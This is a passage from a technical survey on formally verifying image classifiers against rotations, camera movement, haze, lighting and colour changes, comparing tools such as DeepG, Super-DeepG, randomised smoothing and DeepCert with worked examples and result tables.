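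The slope of f is undefined at its corners, but Batten and colleagues prove that the steepest slope elsewhere is a valid slope limit L. Between corners, the slope can be calculated from the brightness differences of the four neighbouring pixels and the speed of the source point.

Using the second line raised the share of verified images from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10° and from 0% to 32% for small shifts. These results are for 50 MNIST digits and a small convolutional network, with a single piece for the whole range and a limit of 30 minutes per image. On a network with six fully connected layers, the verifier could verify hardly any images with or without the second line, but the tighter bounds helped it find counterexamples for more images, 32% instead of 12% under rotations of up to 15°.

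The gain from bent bounds was smaller when the range was already split into pieces. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 2° and sheared by up to 2%, the certified share was 54.2% with DeepG, 65.0% with single lines and a stronger verifier, and 66.0% with bent bounds and the same stronger verifier, so most of the improvement over DeepG came from the verifier.

Bending the bounds can't remove all the error, because the enclosure has to be convex and its lower bound therefore can't follow the hump in the stop-sign pixel's curve. At 5.7° the best lower bound is 0.29, although the true value is 0.80, and adding more lines won't raise it. Splitting the range at the peak closes the gap, because each half of the curve is nearly straight.

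### More pieces, computed faster

Cohen and colleagues, most of them at Airbus or the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, kept DeepG's bounds and made them fast enough to compute for many pieces. The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them (otherwise it could move up), so their tool, Super-DeepG, applies a formula to each sample in turn instead of calling an optimiser. For the correction, it uses a fixed, fine grid of angles instead of repeated halving. A graphics processor can then handle all pixels and grid cells at once.

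Results for one MNIST network show how the approaches compare. The network labelled 98 of 100 unrotated test digits correctly, and the task was to certify it for all rotations from −30° to 30°.

| Method | Pieces | Digits certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV (intervals) | 24,000 | 70 | 2.81 |
| DeepG | 10 | 86 | 48.38 |
| Batten and colleagues | 10 | 91 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 10 | 86 | 1.14 |
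| DeepG | 60 | 98 | 210.72 |
| Super-DeepG | 60 | 98 | 0.40 |

With one-degree pieces, straight lines were enough to certify every digit that the network read correctly. The bent bounds were better for the same number of pieces, but using more pieces helped more. The last row is also faster than the fourth because it uses fewer samples and a coarser grid. On the CIFAR-10 task where DeepG certified 65 of 100 images, Super-DeepG also certified 65, taking 1.90 seconds per image instead of 2,390. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU.

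Super-DeepG also handles TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network, from the 2024 verification competition, was not trained for geometric changes and labelled 59% of the images correctly. For rotations of up to 5°, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images at 3.73 seconds each, which left more than two thirds of the correctly labelled images without a certificate. FGV reached 10% before it ran out of memory. The two tools were almost level on scaling (36% against 35%) and shearing (48% against 47%), so the advantage of linear bounds depends on the transformation.

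For full-sized photographs, some researchers search the transformation parameters, using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) uses this approach to look for the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling on ImageNet classifiers. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, handle networks as large as ResNet152 and vision transformers. Their method, H²V, runs a single curve through the parameter space so that it can search along one dimension instead of several. It estimates how fast the output can change during the search, and if the estimate is too low, it may report that a network is robust when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which the method is sound; outside those conditions, a positive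 result is strong evidence but not proof. They found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks.

Splitting works well because these transformations have few parameters. Dividing the range of each of d parameters into N intervals produces N^d cells, so the amount of computation becomes a serious problem once a specification combines many physical effects.

### Voting over random rotations

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network altogether. Fischer and colleagues take a vote over many copies of an image, each turned by a random angle from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a copy gets the label "stop sign", and q an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The vote then stays the same for every rotation of the original by less than

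> r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10°, p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the radius is 16.4°.

The reason is that turning the sign by γ and then by a random angle β should be the same as turning it by β + γ. The angles behind the votes for the turned sign therefore follow the same bell curve, centred on γ instead of 0. This curve overlaps with the original one, which limits how much the vote can change.

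Interpolation breaks this argument, since rotating an image twice also blurs it twice. The same happens with shifts. For example, shifting the four-pixel row (0, 1, 0, 0) right by half a pixel gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and doing so again gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). A single shift by one pixel gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which differs from the two-step result by 0.61 in L2 norm.

Fischer and colleagues handle this interpolation error with a norm ball. They compute a limit E on the error's L2 length, then make sure no pixel change of length E or less alters the output of the classifier inside the vote. They build this classifier by smoothing the network a second time, with random pixel noise.

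The guarantee is probabilistic for two reasons. First, a program can't compute p exactly, so it estimates p from a finite number of votes, with a small risk of error. Second, finding a tight limit E that holds for every pair of angles takes too much computation. Fischer and colleagues instead use one that holds for all but a small share ρ of the random angles, and put p − ρ and q + ρ in the formula. If ρ is 0.01, the radius in the example shrinks from 16.4° to 15.5°. To check E for a sampled β, they bound the error over all allowed γ with the older technique of intervals and splitting.

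A wide radius requires many votes or a wide spread of angles. With σ = 10°, certifying rotations of up to 30° at 99.9% confidence takes about 5,100 votes, even if all agree and interpolation error is zero. With σ = 30°, about 40 unanimous votes would be enough, but then the network has to recognise signs that are often turned by 60° or more.

In 2020, Fischer and colleagues certified half of the images they tested from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, for rotations of up to 30°. Methods based on linear bounds could not handle images of that size at the time. But the certificate applies to a voting system that has to run the network many times on every image, not to the original network.

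One of their variants also certifies an image that arrives already rotated. This is easy with a norm ball, because if the received image is within ε of the original, the original is within ε of the received image. But rotating an image back doesn't restore the original exactly. The program therefore computes intervals that contain every original that could have produced the received image, and bounds the interpolation error over all of them. DeepG and its successors certify only known, unrotated test images.

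### What the flat image leaves out

All these methods treat the photograph as a flat sheet that turns, slides or stretches. When a camera shifts sideways, a pole in front of the sign moves further across the picture than the sign does and may cover part of it, but these methods move the two together. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) relaxes the flat-sheet assumption by allowing several transformations to act on several objects in one image.

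Shifting an image also leaves gaps at its edges. After a shift of 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, 108 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image have a source outside the original, so the program has to fill them in. Filling them with black is right for MNIST, where the background is black, but on a road photograph it produces a border that no camera would record. Mirroring the pixels near the edge looks more natural, but Durand and colleagues note that any such padding adds content that was never in the image. Enlargement has a related problem, because stretching a distant sign doesn't add the detail that a camera would capture from closer up.

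The formulas for rotation, shift and scaling also leave out perspective. Durand and colleagues show that rolling the camera about its viewing direction rotates the image exactly as the formula does, except at the edges. But tilting the camera up or turning it to the side distorts the image in ways that rotating a flat image cannot reproduce, and driving forward does more than scale the image. They therefore replace these formulas with the exact mapping between two views of a flat surface.

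## Verifying changes of camera position and viewpoint

A moving car's camera photographs a stop sign from a slightly different position in every frame. The camera also dips when the driver brakes and turns with the car. Six numbers describe any such movement, but their effect on the pixels depends on the shape of the scene. For a flat surface such as a sign or a runway, an exact formula gives this effect, and verifiers can bound it much as they bound an image rotation. If the scene has depth, a verifier also needs a model of the scene.

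### The pinhole camera

The pinhole camera model assumes that light travels in straight lines through a single point, the camera's centre. It leaves out blur and lens distortion. A scene point that is X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at the pixel

> u = x_c + f · X/Z, v = y_c + f · Y/Z,

where (x_c, y_c) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. The camera in the earlier examples shows a 1-metre object as 100 pixels wide from 10 metres away, so its focal length is 1,000 pixels.

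The camera's pose consists of three position coordinates and three angles. Roll rotates the camera about its viewing direction, pitch tilts it up or down, and yaw turns it left or right. When the camera moves, a point at q = (X, Y, Z) relative to the old pose is at Rq + t relative to the new one, where R is a 3 × 3 rotation matrix calculated from the angles and t is a shift in metres.

### Two views of a flat surface

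One photograph usually isn't enough to work out what the camera would record from another position. Every point along a ray of light lands on the same pixel, so a pixel doesn't show how far away its content is. That distance matters because near objects shift further across the image than distant ones when the camera moves. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 cm sideways, a pole 5 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and a sign 10 metres away shifts by 10.

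A flat surface removes the ambiguity, because each ray meets it only once. The mapping between two views of such a surface is a homography, and Durand and colleagues start from its standard formula:

> H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K₀⁻¹.

- K₀ and K describe the camera in the first and second view. Each has the rows (f, 0, x_c), (0, f, y_c) and (0, 0, 1), and they are equal if the same camera takes both pictures.
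- R and t are the rotation and shift between the two poses.
- n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface, pointing towards the camera's side, and nᵀ is the same vector written as a row.
- d is the distance from the first camera to the plane of the surface.

The formula takes four steps to derive.

1. Write a pixel of the first picture as p₀ = (u₀, v₀, 1). Then K₀⁻¹p₀ is the direction of its ray, and the scene point is q = s · K₀⁻¹p₀ for some unknown depth s.
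2. Every point on the surface satisfies nᵀq + d = 0, so −nᵀq/d equals 1.
3. The second camera has the point at Rq + t. Multiplying t by −nᵀq/d changes nothing, and it turns the expression into (R − t nᵀ/d) q.
4. Multiplying by K gives three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third gives the new pixel. The depth s cancels in this division.

Suppose a sign 10 metres ahead faces the camera squarely and the car drives 1 metre towards it. Then R is the identity matrix, d = 10, and t and n are both (0, 0, −1). The bracket becomes the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry changed to 0.9, so the formula divides both coordinates, measured from the image centre, by 0.9, and the sign appears about 11% wider and taller. The scaling is uniform only because the sign faces the camera. On a road surface, near markings grow faster than far ones.

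The camera's shift t appears in the formula only as t/d, where d is the distance to the surface. Moving 10 cm when the surface is 1 metre away therefore has the same effect as moving 1 metre when it is 10 metres away. A robustness range in metres means little unless the specification also gives the distance.

If the camera only rotates, t is zero, n and d drop out, and H = KRK₀⁻¹. This holds for a scene of any shape, because turning a camera about its own centre never reveals a surface that was hidden behind another. The scene needs to be flat only if the camera changes position, and in that case Durand and colleagues also assume that nothing passes in front of the surface. They assume the lens distortion is known, so that software can remove it beforehand.

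### One pixel under yaw

As with rotations of a flat image, the program works backwards from each pixel of the new picture to its source in the old one. For a camera that turns right by an angle ψ, the source of the pixel (u, v) is

> u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ),
>
> v₀ = y_c + f · (v − y_c) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ).

Take f = 1,000 and a pixel 300 places to the right of the centre and 200 below it.

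| Yaw | Source, right of centre | Source, below centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 300.0 | 200.0 |
| 1° | 319.1 | 201.1 |
| 5° | 397.9 | 206.2 |
| 10° | 502.9 | 214.4 |

At 5 degrees the source has moved 97.9 pixels to the right and 6.2 pixels down, while the source of the centre pixel has moved only 87.5 pixels and not downwards. Shifting a flat image would move every source by the same amount, so no shift reproduces the turn.

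The division creates a problem that flat rotations don't have. For this pixel, the denominator reaches zero at 73.3 degrees, where the new ray is at right angles to the old viewing direction and the formula breaks down. A verifier has to show that its range of angles excludes this point. It also needs a limit on how fast the source can move within the range. Durand and colleagues prove that the fastest horizontal movement occurs either at an end of the range or at one other angle that they can calculate. Between 0 and 10 degrees, the source in the example moves horizontally by 19.0 to 21.9 pixels per degree.

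With that limit, they can apply the piecewise-linear bounds and Lipschitz optimisation that Batten and colleagues developed for flat rotations. Their version adds the search tolerance to the correction, which a sound bound requires. It is also faster, taking 7.0 seconds per MNIST digit instead of 87.6 for rotations of up to 5 degrees. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 20 degrees, the gap between its upper and lower bounds was 7% smaller. According to the paper's list of corrections, the code for the earlier algorithm omitted a term from the slope limit, which has since been restored. Without that term, the limit can be too low, which would make a proof invalid.

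### Certified shares

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. They passed the pixel bounds to VENUS, a complete verifier that they had adapted to accept such bounds. The table gives the share of images for which VENUS proved that the network predicts the correct label over the whole range of movement.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
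|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The share of cases certified is highest for roll and sideways movement. Under the paper's assumptions, these are exactly a rotation and a shear of the flat image, which Durand and colleagues note are common in training data. Pitch and yaw add perspective distortion, and their certified shares are far lower.

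The translation results are harder to interpret. Their formulas place the picture on level ground below the camera, so moving the camera sideways slants it. That suits a runway or a lane marking, but an upright sign facing the camera would slide sideways without slanting. Each row also varies one number and holds the other five fixed, whereas a moving car changes several at once.

For yaw on MNIST, the certified share depends heavily on the size of the range.

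| Largest yaw | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Some of this fall is probably real. The images came without a focal length, so Durand and colleagues estimated one. They report that the formula breaks down only at 72 degrees or more. This implies that 5 degrees of yaw moves a digit in a 28-pixel-wide image by about 4 pixels, and 10 degrees moves it by nearly 8. MNIST digits have a margin of about 4 pixels, so at 10 degrees part of a wide digit can leave the image.

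The rest may come from the bounds, because these tests didn't split the range into smaller pieces, a step that had helped a lot with flat rotations. The 0% at 10 degrees is not a measured failure rate.

The zeros for traffic signs need even more careful interpretation. The network takes images of 30 × 30 pixels and is one of the three compact sign readers from the verification competition. It reads 81.54% of unaltered German signs correctly, according to the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. Of the 600 cases (six movements for each of 100 images), the main results list 178 as timeouts, so the other 422 finished without a proof. (A longer table in the same paper shows no timeouts for this network.) Durand and colleagues don't count counterexamples separately, so some of the 422 may be signs that the network misread before the camera moved.

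A counterexample from this method also may not be a view that a camera could record, because the verifier searches every image between the lower and upper bounds, a set slightly larger than the set of true views. To confirm a counterexample, one would compute the true view at its yaw angle and run the network on it.

The black border that appears when the camera turns does not explain the zeros, because replacing it with mirrored image content left the traffic-sign results unchanged. On CIFAR-10, however, the same replacement raised the certified share for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees from 34% to 42%. The network is the more likely cause of the zeros, since the competition's tools couldn't prove L∞ robustness for it either. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about how well homography verification would work on a better network.

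### A runway classifier

Aviation is a more natural use, since a runway is flat and lies on the ground. Durand and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. They reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels because verification doesn't yet scale to full-sized ones. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. Its training data included randomly rotated, shifted and distorted images, but they didn't use a training method aimed at robustness.

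The verifier was run only on images that the network already classified correctly. It certified 16% of them for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

The two figures are for changes of very different sizes. Assuming a focal length of 50 pixels, which is plausible for such a small image, turning the camera by 1 degree moves the runway by 0.9 pixels. Moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a runway 500 metres away by only 0.01 pixels. A network that changed its answer over such a small shift would be extraordinarily fragile, so some of the unverified 84% may reflect the verifier's limits instead. Telling fragility from verifier limits would require confirmed counterexamples.

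### Point clouds and voting

Most scenes, such as a desk with a lamp on it, aren't flat, so drawing them from different poses requires a depth for every pixel. A dense point cloud, which is a three-dimensional map of coloured points, can provide these depths. To draw the view from any pose, a program projects each point through the pinhole formula and keeps the nearest point at each pixel.

*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined this with randomised smoothing. The method chooses the label that the network gives most often to views from random camera poses near the true one. If the poses follow a normal distribution, the earlier formula for the certified radius of a rotated image applies, with metres in place of degrees. For example, if the random positions have a standard deviation of 6.1 cm, and the probabilities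 are 0.95 for the winning label and 0.05 for any other, the radius is 10 cm. The program draws each view directly from the map, which also avoids the double interpolation that complicated the certificates for rotated images.

Hu and colleagues built a dataset, MetaRoom, which contains indoor objects and dense maps of whole rooms. They reached 81.7% certified accuracy for camera movements of up to 10 cm forwards or backwards, and also tried the method on a robot arm that carries a camera. This covers far more movement than other results on scenes with depth, but the guarantee is statistical and applies to the voting system. Durand and colleagues point out that the method also needs a map of the scene. Such a map is usually unavailable to a car on an unfamiliar road, though a robot that works in one room can have one.

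Drawing thousands of views per image takes a lot of computation. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024), by the same five researchers, reduces this computation by adding the randomness to the two-dimensional pixels instead of the camera's pose.

### Tiny radii in the competition

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) argues that guarantees that hold only with high probability are not good enough for safety-critical uses, because they are occasionally wrong. The paper extends ordinary neural-network verification to ranges of camera movement. A simplified version of the task has become the MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition. Its networks have four or six layers and sort images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes.

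The competition's ranges of movement are very small. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres along the viewing direction and 0.00025 degrees of rotation as examples. The distance is a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than any vibration of a robot's arm. It shifts the image of an object 2 metres away by at most 0.00014 pixels.

Covering the 10 cm range from the smoothing experiment would take 10,000 such proofs. That might be feasible for one direction of movement, but dividing the range of each of the six pose parameters into 10,000 pieces would require 10²⁴ proofs.

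The benchmark's format makes wider ranges of movement difficult to verify. For each case, the organisers record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes over the range of movement, and the verifier receives only those numbers. Without the camera's position, it can't link the pixels' values to one another or divide the range further. The intervals form a box in pixel space whose sides have different lengths, so the verifier faces much the same problem as with a norm ball, even though the benchmark starts from a physical movement. If a pixel lies at the edge of a dark table against a white wall, even a slight movement of that edge can make the pixel's interval run from dark to white.

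### Rendering inside the verifier

A verifier can keep the camera pose as a variable by analysing how the image is formed as well as the network that processes it. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for a network that steers an aircraft towards a runway using camera images. It uses a mathematical model of the perspective camera to link the aircraft's position to the network's input. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) explains that a neural network can represent this camera model. Joining it to the steering network forms a larger network that takes a few numbers describing the aircraft's position and outputs a steering command.

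An ordinary verifier can then check a box of positions, such as "within 5 metres of the glide path". The specification also becomes more useful because it can require different outputs at different positions, such as a command to go right when the aircraft is too far left, which a requirement that the label stay constant can't express. But the scene must be simple enough to describe in formulas, and according to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, the approach covers only one type of change, a rotation combined with a shift.

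More realistic scenes need a more elaborate renderer. A Gaussian splat scene consists of many soft, partly transparent coloured blobs, which software fits to photographs of a real place. To draw a view, the renderer sorts the blobs by distance and blends them. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) describes a method that applies this process to a continuous range of camera positions and computes constraints on the pixels that every view from the range satisfies.

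Piecewise-linear bounds suit most of the calculation, but not matrix inversion or sorting. The renderer needs matrix inversion for the shape of each blob, and the bounds on the inverse can become very wide, just as 1/x ranges from 1 to 10 when x ranges from 0.1 to 1. Sorting is difficult because a small movement can change which of two blobs is in front. Suppose a white blob and a black blob each let half the light through, against a black background. The pixel has brightness 0.5 if the white blob is in front and 0.25 if the black one is. If the order is uncertain, the bounds have to include both values.

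*Abstract Rendering* reports a speed-up of 2 to 14 times, with no loss of precision, over the only earlier method of this kind, which handles scenes built from triangles. Such a proof applies to the blobs that model the scene and does not establish that they match a real camera's pictures.

### Objects that move separately

Flat cut-outs can sometimes replace a full three-dimensional model. The pole and the sign from the earlier example could each be a cut-out with its own movement. If the camera moves sideways by s metres, the pole shifts by 200s pixels and the sign by 100s, so a single number, s, still determines the whole image.

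*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, by Estornell, Jung and Everett, develops this idea for objects that rotate and shift. Each object has a picture and a mask, a number α at each pixel that is 1 where the object covers it and 0 where it doesn't. The method uses DeepG to compute linear bounds for every picture and mask separately, then combines them. With the pole in front of the sign, the combined value is

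> α · pole + (1 − α) · sign.

If the pole has brightness 0.1 and the sign 0.8, a pixel that the pole's edge may cover ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The formula also needs the part of the sign behind the pole, which a single photograph doesn't contain, so the program must start from a separate picture of each object.

Estornell and colleagues study how a system controlled from camera images behaves over time. They start with a range of states, such as an arm at an angle between 45 and 50 degrees, and bound every image the camera could record. They use those bounds to bound the network's commands, then use the commands and the laws of motion to bound the next states. Repeating the cycle gives a set that contains every state the system can reach.

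They tested it on three standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm. At 100 × 100 pixels in colour, bounding the images for one step took 4.3 seconds for the simplest task and 26.2 seconds for the two-part arm. The sets were informative several steps ahead but grew looser with each step. They also tended to be looser at higher resolution, perhaps because larger images are harder to bound, or because each resolution had its own trained network and the networks behaved differently.

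These scenes contain a few clean shapes whose motion follows known equations. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would also require a guarantee that the simulation matches reality.

### From an image back to the pose

A proof for a range of poses applies to an image only if the camera took it from within that range. Satellite positioning can supply the pose but can be jammed, and most image-based methods give an estimate without a guarantee. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff reverse the verification problem by starting from an image and computing a set of poses that is guaranteed to contain the true one.

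The method needs a target of known shape and size. For example, a stop sign 76 cm wide that appears 100 pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 0.76 × 1,000/100 = 7.6 metres away. If each edge is uncertain by half a pixel, the width is between 99 and 101 pixels, and the distance is between 7.52 and 7.68 metres. When the sign appears 20 pixels wide, the same uncertainty puts the distance between 36.2 and 40.0 metres.

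The full method handles all six pose numbers and any target made of flat polygons.

1. Beforehand, divide the possible poses into boxes. For each box, compute every pixel that the target could cover and the region where each of its corners could appear.
2. When an image arrives, discard the boxes that can't account for it.
3. In the remaining boxes, each corner of the target must lie in one of the bright pixels in its region. Turn this into linear constraints on the pose, and keep the poses that satisfy the constraints for all corners.

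The images come from an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness, so each pixel is either on or off. Real recordings contain stray pixels, so the guarantee allows up to a fixed number of pixels to differ from the ideal image, which defines an L0 ball around that image. It also assumes that noise never switches off a pixel along the target's edges. The method therefore describes the camera's movement in physical quantities and uses a norm ball only for the remaining noise.

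Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff simulated an aircraft landing at 100 random poses with three kinds of runway marking. They also recorded 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, while a motion-capture system measured the true pose. The noise budget for the recordings was 3,072 pixels, or 1% of each 640 × 480 image. The computed set contained the true pose in every test. The table gives the set's average size as a share of all poses considered.

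| Target | Share of poses left | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30", simulated | 0.16% | 2.81 |
| Runway letter "R", simulated | 0.30% | 2.10 |
| Runway stripes, simulated | 0.64% | 2.10 |
| Vehicle sign, raw recording | 5.54% | 3.39 |
| Vehicle sign, after noise removal | 1.17% | 2.14 |

These percentages make the remaining uncertainty seem smaller than it is, because they measure volume in six dimensions. If every range shrank equally, 5.54% of the volume would leave each range at 62% of its original length, and 1.17% would leave it at 48%. Each position in the sign test could initially vary by 1 metre, so about half a metre of uncertainty would remain. The reduction is probably uneven, and the position may be known much better than this, but the volume percentage alone can't show whether it is.

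The success on all 138 recordings is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the researchers chose the noise budget from measured noise levels. A noisier image could exceed the budget, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The researchers also list bad weather and deliberate changes to the target as open problems. A sticker across the edge of the sign could remove the pixels the method assumes are reliable.

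## Verifying changes of lighting, weather and blur

A sign stays in the same place in the image when the light, haze or focus changes, so a verifier doesn't have to trace where each pixel's content came from, which it must do for a rotation. Several of these changes are also linear in their parameters, so a program can add one layer to the network and let a standard verifier search the parameters directly. Other changes, such as the blur of a particular lens, first need an approximation that a verifier can handle.

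### A layer in front of the network

A change of contrast and brightness replaces each pixel value x with

> x′ = a · x + b.

The photograph is fixed, so x is a known number, and only a and b vary. A pixel of brightness 0.2, for example, becomes 0.2a + b. A neural network layer also computes sums of weights times inputs, so a new layer placed before the network can make this change to the photograph. Its inputs are a and b, and the pixel values are the weights on a. The enlarged network takes two numbers and returns the scores for each label, so the verifier searches a rectangle of values for a and b instead of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

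Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs per pixel enforce this exactly, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, gave an early encoding of photometric changes together with the network, which they had trained on handwritten digits. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, generalized the idea in Semantify-NN, a tool that works with any verifier built for norm balls.

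Haze needs only one variable. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, use the formula

> x′ = (1 − e) · x + e · C,

where C is the colour of the haze and e runs from 0 (clear air) to 1 (nothing but haze). Rewriting it as x + e · (C − x) gives the layer: the weight for each pixel is C − x, and the constant term is x.

The three-pixel toy network illustrates the benefit of the layer. Its image is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), its "stop sign" score is pixel 1 plus pixel 3, and its "speed limit" score is pixel 1 plus pixel 2. White haze (C = 1) turns the image into (0.5 + 0.5e, 0.2 + 0.8e, 0.9 + 0.1e). "Stop sign" then leads by pixel 3 minus pixel 2, or 0.7 − 0.7e, which is positive for every e below 1.

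A verifier that searches over pixel values instead of e proves a weaker guarantee. Pixel 2 changes the most, by 0.8e, so an L∞ ball needs that radius to contain the hazy images. The ball also lets pixel 3 get darker by 0.8e, which white haze never does, and the guaranteed lead shrinks to 0.7 − 1.6e. Giving each pixel its own range rules out this darkening but still allows a hazy pixel 2 with a clear pixel 3.

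| What the verifier searches | Guaranteed lead | Proof succeeds for haze below |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | 0.7 − 1.6e | 0.44 |
| A separate range for each pixel | 0.7 − 0.8e | 0.875 |
| The haze level e | 0.7 − 0.7e | 1 |

Enumeration, which Pei and colleagues used for rotations, can check the simplest changes without a verifier. In an 8-bit picture, a uniform brightness shift of up to 0.1 in either direction produces only 51 different images. A contrast factor between 0.8 and 1.2 produces at most about 13,000, and the two changes together produce at most about 670,000. With a third or fourth parameter, enumeration soon becomes impractical.

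### Haze on speed signs

DeepCert uses testing or proof to search for the lowest level of haze, contrast change or blur at which a network misclassifies an image. For the proofs, Paterson and colleagues gave the haze formula to Marabou, a complete verifier, as constraints added to those that describe the network. They proved results only for haze and relied on testing for contrast and blur.

A comparison of two small networks that read German speed signs measured the haze each could withstand and the smallest L∞ change that caused an error. For one photograph, the smallest harmful L∞ change was 0.002 on the first network and 0.006 on the second, so the second was three times as robust by that measure. However, the first withstood more haze, up to 0.623 compared with 0.525. On another photograph, both networks failed at an L∞ change of 0.002, but their haze limits were 0.451 and 0.225. The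 norm-ball result was therefore a poor guide to which network would perform better in fog.

Testing found the same haze limit as the proof on all 30 speed-sign images, but it missed an error on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The test reported a first error at haze 0.365, whereas Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network mislabelled the photograph at levels from 0.0723 to 0.15, labelled it correctly at 0.18 and 0.2, and mislabelled it again at 0.365. The test halves its search range at each step, which works only if an error persists as the haze thickens. Because the label was wrong at 0.5 and correct at 0.25, the test never tried levels below 0.25.

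A useful specification also limits haze to levels at which a person can still read the sign. At e = 1, the upper end of the range, every sign becomes the same solid colour, so no network can label all of them correctly. Both of the larger networks in the study assigned that blank image to one class of speed sign, so they appeared almost fully robust to haze on signs of that class.

The contrast formula in *DeepCert* looks unsuitable for a linear layer, because it divides by the parameter:

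> x′ = (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε).

If a stands for 1/(1 − ε), however, the same formula becomes x′ = 0.5 + a · (x − 0.5), which is linear in a. As ε goes from 0 to 0.5, a goes from 1 to 2. With the two ReLUs that limit each pixel, a verifier could prove this property as directly as the one for haze.

Proofs about brightness also tend to succeed more often than proofs about noise. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports that widening the brightness range barely changed the share of cases that a verifier proved, while widening the noise range reduced it sharply. This follows partly from the definitions. If brightness means a uniform shift and noise means an L∞ ball, the ball contains every shift of the same size, so a network can't do worse on brightness, and the informative result is how much better it does.

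Uniform haze is a simplification, since distant objects lose more contrast than near ones. If haze removes half of an object's contrast at 50 metres, it removes three quarters at 100 metres. A single e suits a cropped image of a sign, because the whole sign is at nearly the same distance. For a whole road scene, the specification would need a distance for every pixel.

### Colour and gamma

Changes of colour aren't linear, but some consist of straight pieces, which ReLUs can reproduce exactly. Mohapatra and colleagues describe a colour by its hue, saturation and lightness. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, here numbered from 0 to 6, with red at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2 and blue at 4. As the hue h of a pure colour moves round the wheel, its red value stays at 1, falls steadily to 0, stays there and then rises again:

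> red = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

At h = 1.5, halfway between yellow and green, this gives 0.5. Green and blue have similar formulas. For a paler or darker pixel, the program multiplies the result by one number and adds another. Neither number depends on the change of hue. Saturation and lightness can also be written using ReLUs.

The table shows results for a small network that classifies German traffic signs, averaged over test images. The first four columns of figures give the largest change that the verifier certified. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found an error. This is an upper bound on the change that any method could certify.

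| Change | L∞ ball | Range per pixel | Layer | Layer with input splitting | Smallest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

With splitting, the proofs reach 91% to 98% of the distance to the nearest known error. A hue change of 2.310 is 139 degrees of the colour wheel, more than enough to turn red into green, so this network seems to rely little on hue. These figures are optimistic because Mohapatra and colleagues picked one wrong label at random for each image and certified only that the network wouldn't choose that one.

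A theorem in the same paper explains why splitting matters for hue. If a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in a single pass, its proof also covers every average of those images. The average of a red sign and a cyan sign is grey, and the average of many hues may lose a detail that the network needs. A single pass over a wide range of hues can therefore fail even if the network handles every real hue correctly. Brightness and haze don't have this problem as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1, because the average of two hazy versions of a photograph is a version with an intermediate level of haze.

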